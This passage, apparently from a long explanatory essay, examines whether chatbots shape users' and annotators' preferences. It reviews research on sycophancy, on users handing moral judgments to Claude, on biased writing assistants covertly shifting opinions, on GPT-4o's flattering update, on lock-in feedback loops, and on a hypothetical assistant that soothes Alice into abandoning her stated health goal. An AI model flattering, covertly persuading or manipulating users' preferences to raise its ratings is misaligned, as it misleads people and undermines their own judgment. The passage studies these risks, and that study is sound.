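A randomized experiment would avoid this problem. A developer could randomly assign new annotators to spend three months comparing either heavily formatted answers or plain ones, then give everyone the same test pairs. Testing them again a month later would show whether any difference lasted. If each person casts one vote, detecting a rise in support for the list from 60% to 75% would take about 150 people per group. Detecting a rise to 65% would take nearly 1,500 per group, about three and a half times as many people as Schroeder and colleagues had in their whole experiment.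 Asking each person for many votes would reduce these numbers, but individual ratings are noisy. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found poor agreement between single raters of text, and reaching good reliability took about nine times as many ratings. A shift of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed in ordinary preference data.

A cheaper test would be to have today's annotators judge the same pairs of summaries that people judged in 2020. If reading chatbots has changed people's taste, today's annotators should choose the more chatbot-like summary more often than the 2020 annotators did. The texts would be identical, though the two groups would differ in other ways.

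People who have never read a chatbot's answers are now hard to find, which is a problem for all of these tests, and some of these people have avoided chatbots because they dislike the writing. An experiment can therefore only add to what annotators have already read. If taste changes most in the first weeks of reading chatbots, as Zajonc's results suggest it might, three more months of reading might make no measurable difference.

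## Evidence from users

Annotators mostly judge answers to other people's questions, while users ask about their own marriages, jobs and symptoms. A chatbot can therefore affect what users believe and do, as well as how they like answers to be laid out. Experiments show that a biased writing assistant can shift people's opinions in a single sitting. Users also tend to rate conversations highly when they have let the model make a personal judgment for them. But none of the studies below followed people long enough to show that chatbots had caused a lasting change in what they like.

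### Handing over a judgment

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, lead her to act against her values, or lead her to an *inauthentic* value judgment, one that doesn't reflect her own values. They use "values" to mean principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing likes.

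In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She thinks the forest matters, but a chatbot pressures her, without her noticing, into believing that economic needs should come first. She has the facts right, but her judgment is inauthentic because it isn't her own. The same would be true if she cared most about jobs and the chatbot had pressured her into protecting the forest.

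Inauthentic judgments and shaped preferences overlap only partly. The annotator's taste for bulleted sleep advice is shaped, but it is too shallow to conflict with her values. The definition also has trouble with cases like Friedman's dutiful wife. If the chatbot gradually changed the woman's values along with her judgment about the forest, the two would match again, and nothing would look inauthentic.

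A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, "moderate" meant that the user regularly asked the model to decide what was right or wrong, for instance whether she was a good person. "Severe" meant that she systematically left her moral judgments to it. Over 95% of the ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

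| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or society, and under 1% of those on software.

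Users usually asked for Claude's judgment, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and Claude gave it instead of helping them work out what they thought. It called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", for example, and wrote messages for users to send word for word, but few users pushed back.

### High ratings and later regrets

The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher rate of thumbs-ups than conversations in general. This held for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

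Some users later regretted what they had done. About 1 in 5,600 of the 1.5 million conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then came back upset. The paper illustrates these complaints with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief were more common, at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and most of these users kept believing it.

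Among the rated conversations, the share of thumbs-ups was below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. The low ratings are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and someone who has just complained that a message ruined her relationship is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The high ratings in the false-belief cases are more worrying, because users can't mark a conversation down for a harm they haven't noticed.

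These figures don't come from a controlled comparison, because users chose which conversations to rate and never saw what a less obliging Claude would have said. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran an experiment that avoids both problems. They randomly assigned about 400 people to four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different hidden instructions. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement. Two had instructions to flatter and agree, one more strongly than the other, and the ordinary version had neither kind.

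In a separate test, a user repeatedly pressed the model to accept wrong answers. The accuracy-first version scored 82%, the ordinary version 60%, and the most flattering version 9%. Yet participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Extra flattery brought no significant gain over the ordinary version, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark.

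The participants were discussing policies or improving emails, so they had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy. Their ratings mainly show that people find it less pleasant to talk to a model that contradicts them. People presumably disliked being contradicted long before chatbots, so the experiment is good evidence that people rate agreement more highly, but it doesn't show that chatbots created that preference.

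### Reward models and the wish to defer

A reward model might correct for users' liking for such answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to make a judgment for the user, for instance by asking it what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the reward model to pick the best answer from larger and larger samples of them.

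The reward model picked answers that took over the user's judgment at almost the same rate when it had more answers to choose from. The rate would have fallen if the model scored such answers lower than others, and risen if it scored them higher. So the reward model sometimes chose such an answer when a better one was available, but it didn't favor them as consistently as users' ratings seem to. However, the model labelling the answers was unreliable. It sometimes labelled identical advice differently because one answer had added something like "but you know best". Random errors of this kind would hide a weak preference in either direction.

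Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may expose a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but also that they may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People have long taken their hardest decisions to priests, doctors and astrologers. If a user would have asked an astrologer whether to leave her husband, and been just as pleased with a firm answer, then Claude's outputs didn't shape her preference for one.

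Deferring isn't always a mistake. The researchers compare it to trusting a doctor, which can help or harm a patient depending on how the doctor uses that trust. Ratings alone can't show whether a rating should count when it reflects a user's wish to be told what to do.

If chatbots were creating this wish, it should grow as people use them more. Moderate and severe potential did become more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. But the users who send feedback may have changed over that year, or people may have grown more willing to discuss private matters. As models improved, users also had fewer simple errors to complain about, which would increase the share of feedback about everything else. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

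### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments can show more directly whether a model changes people's minds. The latest results seem to conflict, probably because only some of the models favored one side.

In one half of their experiment, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policies with the model, including a four-day working week. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions of the model, although those who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. Each version had only about 50 users, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The versions differed in how they treated whatever opinion the user brought, and none was instructed to argue for a particular policy.

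In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues report two experiments with 2,582 people, using a model set up to favor one side of an issue. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, everyone wrote a short essay about standardized tests in schools. Some wrote without suggestions, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words, all favoring the tests, which they could add by pressing tab.

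Afterwards, people who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than those who had written alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who hadn't accepted any suggestions. Reading the model's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group. So the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift, and something about seeing them while writing must matter.

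Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions on the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. People who then wrote with the model's biased suggestions shifted their opinions in the direction of the bias, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

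This makes Colburn's test for covert influence harder to use. The test assumes that someone who learns the true explanation of her opinion will either find another reason for it or disown it. These participants learned that the suggestions were biased, but they probably didn't accept that the bias explained their own opinions. A cinema-goer may likewise believe that hidden adverts work on other people but not on him. So keeping an opinion after a warning is poor evidence of endorsing it on reflection.

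*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests why people don't notice the model's influence. Interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions show that reading and judging suggestions had become a central part of the work and took away from thinking up ideas. The writers felt fully in control because they could always change the text. Participants in a 2023 experiment by some of the same researchers were also unaware of the model's influence. One of those researchers, Mor Naaman, told AIhub (*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

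The effect is convincing, but the researchers biased the suggestions on purpose and measured opinions soon after the writing. Dolan reports that nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repetition. An opinion about school tests is also different from a preference between two chatbot answers, though someone who has just come to favor the tests will probably prefer an answer that defends them.

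### Text that drifts from what the writer meant

People may also approve text that says something slightly different from what they think. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote a paragraph on each writer's behalf. Sometimes it was given the writer's paragraph or list of reasons, and sometimes only the rating.

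The researchers asked people to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. People changed it only 23% of the time, and usually very little. Even when the model was given only a number, they edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs. Many of them therefore accepted reasons that the model had guessed. Some may have agreed with those reasons, and others may not have cared enough to edit a paragraph for a survey.

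*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a related experiment from March 2026. The researchers asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They barred 45 from using a model and let the other 55 use one however they liked, though 12 of those refused to let it write any of their essay. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to say their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. But participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

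The researchers' second study avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three recent models. The models' revisions changed the meaning more than the students' did, and they all moved the essays in much the same direction. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When correcting the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and no longer supports the conclusion.

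If users write their feedback with a model's help, a developer who reads it may be learning partly from the model's output rather than from the users' own opinions. Writing this way might also change those opinions. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, though the autocomplete experiments couldn't confirm this. In the same way, a student who rereads her corrected essay might conclude that she likes self-driving cars more than she thought.

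### Why liking machine prose proves little

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, 28 trained readers and 516 general readers chose between pairs of passages of up to 450 words without knowing who had written them. In each pair, one passage was by a model and the other by a writer with the same graduate training in creative writing as the trained readers. Both imitated the same well-known author. The table shows how often readers thought the model's passage was better written. The second column of figures comes from the paper, and the first is calculated from its odds ratios.

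| Readers | Model that had only been prompted | Model trained on the author's works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained in creative writing | About 27% | 58% |
| General readers | About 57% | 70% |

Companies train their models on people's ratings, so we should expect general readers to like chatbot prose even if reading a lot of it hasn't changed their taste. If annotators in 2022 rewarded smooth and predictable sentences, later models would please readers who share that taste, including those who had never used a chatbot.

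The study's own results also count somewhat against familiarity as the explanation. Detection software recognized 97% of the prompted model's passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the passages from models trained on the authors' works. If general readers liked machine prose because it sounded like a chatbot, they should have liked the second group of passages less, but they liked them more. This isn't conclusive, since the extra training may have improved the writing enough to make up for any loss of familiarity.

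Exposure could just as well explain the trained readers' taste. People with writing degrees have spent years reading literary fiction and one another's drafts, and the trained readers in this study also wrote the human passages, though they never judged their own. They may have preferred the human passages to the prompted model's because they judge quality well, or because they like the kind of prose they read while learning to write. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about the writing quality of the prompted passages. They scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so their 57% doesn't reflect a shared taste.

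### How much people change anyway

A developer could address this by testing the same readers before and after a year of using chatbots, but would have to allow for people changing their answers without any influence from a model. *Moral Change or Noise?*, which Keswani and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, measured such changes in moral choices. More than 400 people took part in three to five sessions and chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up at different times, people changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time. Several also changed how they weighed the patients' characteristics.

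Suppose that 60 out of 100 users prefer the bulleted sleep advice today, and that each has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer next month for no particular reason. About six will switch to the plain sentence and four to the list. Ten people will change their answers, but support for the list will fall only from 60 to 58. A developer who attributed the four switches to the list to chatbots would be wrong, because all four happened by chance.

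A change in a user's preference isn't evidence that a model caused it. Evidence of shaping would be a change in a particular direction that doesn't appear in a comparison group, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues found in their second experiment. Claude users have also changed in one direction, by handing over more judgments, but there is no comparison group for that change.

### GPT-4o, flattering and then missed

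OpenAI twice had to decide how to interpret users' liking for GPT-4o. The first time was in April 2025, after an update made the model flatter users. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In a fuller account published a few days later, OpenAI explained why it had trusted the users in its trial over expert testers who had doubts. The users' thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and usage of the model all looked good. None of the testers had specifically flagged flattery, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it. The company later called its decision "the wrong call" and promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when trial users are happy.

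This episode can be explained without assuming that AI shaped users' preferences. People already enjoyed praise before chatbots existed, and a thumbs-up records how a user felt about one answer at the time. Someone can enjoy hearing that her business plan is brilliant and still not want an adviser who says so every time.

The second episode began in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The company brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering April update months earlier, so the protesters weren't asking for that version back.

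Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 of the posts. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, for instance as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some people had spent a long time learning how to get good results from it. Many also objected to losing the choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger analysis, found that about 10% of the posts it could classify were about users' rights and how companies govern AI. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public, so these percentages describe the protest, not ChatGPT users in general.

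A preference for GPT-4o over GPT-5 was almost by definition shaped by GPT-4o, because nobody could miss it without having used it. The same is true of missing a friend. The preference was also the opposite of sour grapes, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, because these users asked for GPT-4o more loudly once it was gone. The influence doesn't look covert, at least on the surface, since people could say what they missed. Whether they endorsed the preference on reflection is harder to judge, because although many defended it in public, people who are attached to a companion usually defend the attachment.

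If a protester had compared an answer from each model and voted for GPT-4o's, her vote wouldn't have shown why she preferred it. A designer who had built her work around GPT-4o mainly needed time to switch, and someone who objected to losing the choice needed a menu that offered both models. Only people who liked how GPT-4o talked gave OpenAI a reason to make later models talk the same way, and that reason is open to dispute in the case of those who saw it as a friend.

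OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, or about 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, as Fortune (2026) assumed. Some of them objected that the newer models discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

The return of GPT-4o looks a little like Elster's reversal test, since people got back the option they had lost. The 0.1% may understate how many of them still wanted it after a few months with something else, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and many people never change a default. The newer models had also become more like it. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back partly because some paying users preferred its "conversational style and warmth", and it says that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. So a taste that people had acquired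 or strengthened by using one model influenced the design of its successors. OpenAI also added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, so that people who want a friendlier chatbot can choose one.

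## What happens when the cycle repeats

GPT-4o influenced its users, who in turn influenced later models, completing one cycle. Companies release new models several times a year, so a small effect could build up with each release. Developers might not notice, because people who get their opinions from the same source tend to agree with one another.

### What a hundred annotators are worth

A developer who treats annotators as evidence hires many of them so that their errors cancel out, but errors that everyone shares don't cancel. Survey statisticians measure the loss with a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. If n people judge the same items and c is the average correlation between their errors, they carry about as much information as

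n/(1 + (n - 1)c)

people whose errors are independent. With c at 0, 100 annotators count as 100. With c at 0.1, they count as 100/10.9, or about nine. Hiring another 900 would add less than one more, because the effective number can never exceed 1/c, which here is ten.

A correlation of 0.1 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that ten people answering questions about what follows from a short text count as four to six independent people, which implies a correlation between about 0.08 and 0.16. Chatbots may not be the cause of this correlation, since some questions mislead almost everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that three people judging the emotion in a video clip are all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

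AI judges share even more of their errors. Kohli found that nine models from seven families counted as only about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Better models don't solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies and found an error correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Each model was over 90% accurate, but the second and third opinions added little.

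Developers often check the quality of their data by measuring how much annotators agree, but shared errors also raise agreement. In a hypothetical example, each annotator picks the more useful of two answers 70% of the time. With c at 0.1, any two annotators agree on about 62% of pairs. If they all start reading the same chatbot and c rises to 0.3, they agree on about 71%, though none of them has become more accurate. A panel of 100 now provides only as much information as three independent people, down from nine. Schroeder and colleagues warn of this effect when annotators see the same model's suggestions.

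It is less clear whether reading the same chatbot raises c once the suggestions are off the screen. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting, where answers can eventually be checked against events. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* reports that in one large tournament, forecasters who saw their teammates' forecasts were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Teams may not have been assigned at random, so something else might explain the difference. When a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, reading it is more like seeing a teammate's forecast than receiving the same training.

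*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this kind of influence on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what language models predict, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was going to happen. The test was weak, with roughly a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when people had had ChatGPT for only about two months.

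Exposure to AI can also make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, one group worked on 15 cases with AI help and then 15 more alone. On the later cases, its members averaged 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for people who had never had help. Shared errors lowered the accuracy of the group's combined verdict by about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the unassisted group. The assisted group had apparently learned something, like the programmer who came to value tests. So a developer can't infer c from how much annotators use AI, and has to measure it against answers from people with a different history.

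### Evidence counted twice

The formula for effective judges describes a single round of judging. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models many rounds. It uses *lock-in* to mean a state in which a belief or value has become dominant and is hard to change even when there is reason to.

Suppose 100 people and a chatbot are trying to estimate an unknown number, such as how many minutes of sleep a regular bedtime adds. In each round, every person makes a private observation, which is noisy but right on average. Her *private estimate* is the average of her observations so far. Her *combined estimate* mixes her private estimate with what the chatbot told her, giving more weight to whichever seems more certain. The chatbot receives only the combined estimates, merges them, and announces the result to everyone before the next round.

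Trust determines how much weight each side gives the other. If a person's trust in the chatbot is 1, she gives its stated certainty full weight, and if it is 0.1, she gives it a tenth of that weight. The chatbot's trust in each person works the same way and represents how strongly it learns from her.

Each person treats the chatbot's announcement as new evidence, even though it partly repeats what she told the chatbot earlier. She therefore counts her own observations twice and becomes too confident. The chatbot learns from her overconfidence and passes it on to everyone else, who make the same mistake. Qiu and colleagues compare this to developers who train on preference data as if the model had not influenced it.

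Whether the double counting dies out or takes over depends on a threshold. If N is the number of people plus the chatbot, lock-in occurs when

(N - 1) × (chatbot's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the chatbot) > 1

With N at 101 and trust at 0.1 each way, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If each of the 100 people gives the chatbot one unit of certainty and it counts each unit at a tenth, it gets 10 units. Each person then counts those 10 at a tenth and gets 1 unit back, so old evidence returns at full strength and is added to what they already have. In simulations at exactly this level, the group still moved towards the truth but became overconfident.

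With trust at 0.11, each round trip multiplies the weight of the old evidence by 1.21, so after ten trips it counts nearly seven times as much as at the start. New observations keep arriving at the same rate, so they soon hardly count, and any errors in the early observations become permanent. With trust at 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, so the old evidence loses weight with each trip and the group finds the right answer.

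The central theorem must contain a slip in notation. In the theorem as printed, the private estimate, μ̂, has no chance of settling on the true value above the threshold. But a private estimate is an average of a person's own observations, so it approaches the true value however much that person trusts the chatbot. The proof in the appendix is about the combined estimate, ν̂, and the theorem makes sense only if it is about ν̂ too. The correction matters because it means that people above the threshold still have good evidence of their own but have stopped giving it any weight.

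The theorem also doesn't give the size of the group's error. "False" means only that the estimate doesn't settle on exactly the right value. With trust at 0.11, a rough calculation from the equations gives a typical final error of 2% to 3% of the typical error in a single observation. The error is this small because the group pools about 20 rounds of observations from 100 people before new evidence stops mattering. With trust at 0.5 each way, the final error is still only about a tenth of the error in a single observation.

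However, this assumes that people's errors are independent. If the errors in each round had a correlation of 0.1, the final error at a trust of 0.11 would rise to about 7%. If everyone's observations were biased in the same direction in every round, private estimates would also be wrong, and no level of trust would fix that. The largest errors would therefore come from shared mistakes at the start, which the cycle would then keep people from correcting.

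Millions of users may not be enough to cross the threshold, because trust in each person usually shrinks as the group grows. If a developer hires ten times as many annotators and gives each a tenth of the influence, the number of annotators multiplied by the influence of each stays the same. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that people may learn less from a poll of 5 million strangers than from talking to five friends.

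### Simulated people and real users

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with views on a topic taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that saw the group's opinions and announced one of its own. The simulated people then updated their views, and another model placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions started out varied and ended up clustered near 0.1 or 0.9.

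The instructions are probably part of why opinions moved to the ends of the scale. They described the authority as an expert, told the simulated people that they were keen to update, and required "a unambiguous stance", forbidding them to call the issue complex. The simulated people also received no new evidence from outside the group.

Language models also lose variety even when they have no group to conform to. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the spread of AI agents' opinions shrank by 44% over ten rounds when each agent worked alone, and by 70% to 86% when they could influence one another. Groups that include real people may keep more variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on rewriting stories in which groups of AI agents lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI kept more of it. The simulation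 therefore illustrates how lock-in could happen but is poor evidence of how quickly real people would converge.

To study real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website. After removing suspected automated use, they had about 740,000 conversations from one year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

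Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in people's messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5. People may have moved some kinds of tasks from one model to the other, though the researchers doubt this explains the whole difference. As people used the chatbot more, diversity tended to fall among heavy users but rose among lighter users, perhaps because they were discovering new things to do with it.

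On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards on all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other causes would change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and controlled for things like language and conversation length, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

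Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". A new version might be better at certain tasks, and people might use it more for those tasks without changing their beliefs. The data also can't show that the new version had learned from opinions that an older one had shaped, which the cycle requires. The measure counts topics rather than positions, so two people who argue opposite sides of abortion add the same concept, while two who agree about everything may add different ones. A randomized trial in which a company gave some users the new version later than others would remove some of these doubts.

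### Models that drift apart

Both the theory and the simulation assume a single chatbot that learns from everybody. In reality people choose between chatbots, which could push tastes apart instead of together. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiral in which people with different politics choose different models, each model learns from its own users, and the models, as they grow apart, attract users who differ even more.

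The evidence about choice comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. This held even when participants were paid for accurate answers.

Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated users whose preferences were based on opinion surveys. The users were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ most. The two copies of one small open model answered 41% of the questions differently. The figure was 21% for another model and 12% for a third. In every run, the differences on average matched the politics of the feedback.

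A 90/10 split is probably much more extreme than any real chatbot's audience, and the researchers deliberately used strong training. With gentler training, the two models gave different answers to only 3% to 4% of the questions. The results show that feedback from different audiences can make two models answer differently, but not that this has happened in any commercial product.

The researchers combined the two parts in a simulation of 5,000 users and four models. When users cared enough about political fit and models learned fast enough from their users, small initial differences between the models grew. A model that began slightly to the left of the others usually stayed to their left and moved further left. Nobody has yet tested whether real users would notice such differences and switch models because of them.

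This mechanism doesn't depend on politics. People who like bulleted lists might settle on one chatbot and people who like prose on another, and each chatbot might then give its users more of what they like. In the simulation, users switch models but keep their politics, so models can drift apart without shaping anyone's preferences. If using a chatbot also strengthened people's tastes, the two groups would separate faster.

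Pooling feedback reduces the drift. In a small test with one model, the two copies disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 17% when half the feedback came from the whole population, and 4% when all of it did. But pooling also returns everyone to the single cycle that worries Qiu and colleagues. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a mathematical model of how people's writing changes, finds that shared feedback leaves the least variety in the long run and personalized feedback preserves the most. Personalization doesn't prevent lock-in, though. Qiu and colleagues argue that it replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user.

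Developers therefore have to choose between risks, and the right choice probably depends on the subject. Different tastes in layout do no harm, so there is little reason to pool them. A shared source of political facts has obvious value, but somebody must decide whose feedback to pool and how much weight to give minorities.

### What a taste can get wrong

Qiu and colleagues prove that a group can miss a true value. The idea of a true value makes sense for minutes of sleep, but there may be none for whether sleep advice should come as a list. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes a cycle that doesn't require a true value. A model produces several candidates, a user picks the one that best fits her current taste, and the developer retrains the model on what she picked, while her taste drifts towards what the model now produces.

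When there is no right answer, as with whether to use lists, the result of repeated training can depend on whether the chatbot or its users adapt faster. In a simplified example, 60% of users prefer lists, while the chatbot uses them in 90% of its answers. In every round, the chatbot moves halfway towards the users' figure, and the users' figure moves a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's. The two meet at 65%. If instead the users move halfway and the chatbot a tenth, they meet at 85%. Either way, the chatbot ends up matching users' tastes, and the preference data look equally good.

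A shaped taste can still be wrong in some ways. It may rest on a false belief, for instance if people like lists because they wrongly think lists are easier to follow. That belief can be compared with a true value, so the lock-in model applies fairly directly. A panel's taste can also be a wrong estimate of the public's, although the public's taste may be changing too. And as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, a recorded choice may not reflect a stable preference, in which case the error is in the record rather than the taste.

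Identifying other kinds of error requires a standard from outside the model. A person might have a taste they would give up on reflection, after living with a real alternative, or the taste might be bad in itself. Qiu and colleagues mention slavery and racism as harmful views that a society could converge on even where there is no objective truth. They may well be right, but their theorem can't establish this because it contains no measure of harm.

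Loss of variety can also be an error if different people are better off with different things. Suppose lists suit one user and prose suits another, but both drift into wanting the same mixture. Each now wants something that suits her less, even if the average preference across users is unchanged. Falling diversity is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't prove an error, because people also become more alike when they all discover something good.

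### Forces from outside the cycle

*Model collapse* can happen when developers repeatedly train models on text from earlier models. As *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes, rare kinds of text become rarer and variety shrinks over successive generations. For example, if 1% of a model's answers are in a certain style and the next model learns from 100 randomly chosen answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them is in that style. The next model may then never produce that style, in which case later models can't learn it from the ones before them.

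Model collapse can happen without anyone's taste changing. Developers can still measure the loss against the original human text, and adding fresh human text can bring the missing styles back. When the cycle repeats through people's preferences, the judges' tastes may also have changed, so they may vote against a style that the developer restores.

Outside influences can still make a large difference. In the simplified example, suppose users' other reading pulls their taste a tenth of the way back towards 60% in every round. Users and chatbot then both end up at 60%, whichever adapts faster. In this version, even a very weak pull has this effect, although it takes longer.

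RLHF makes this harder because it exaggerates majorities. In the earlier sleep example, 60% support for lists became 84% of the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot moves towards that exaggerated share in each round, and users' other reading influences them as much as before, about 80% of users end up preferring lists and the chatbot uses them in nearly every answer. If the outside influence is three times as strong, the share of users who prefer lists falls to about 69%. These numbers are invented, but a developer who wants to limit drift should probably look at how strongly training amplifies a majority, as well as at what annotators read.

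Qiu and colleagues name two real influences from outside the cycle: people checking facts, and models gaining abilities without learning them from human opinion. The second matters more now that developers train models on problems with checkable answers, but neither has much effect on tastes. Outside influence on tastes has to come from books, friends, rival chatbots and new annotators, and it weakens as more of what friends and annotators read comes from the same few models.

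## Which preferences to serve when the system can change them

In the cycles described above, people's tastes drifted as a side effect of training on what they liked. But a system that gets its score from people can also raise that score by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries does this better than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she goes back to fast food and ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

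The assistant can't serve both Alice's earlier preferences and her later ones. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical framework for cases like this and used it to compare eight ways of choosing between the two.

### A reward function that can change

Researchers often describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, called the *horizon*. If R represents a person's preferences, those preferences never change in this setup.

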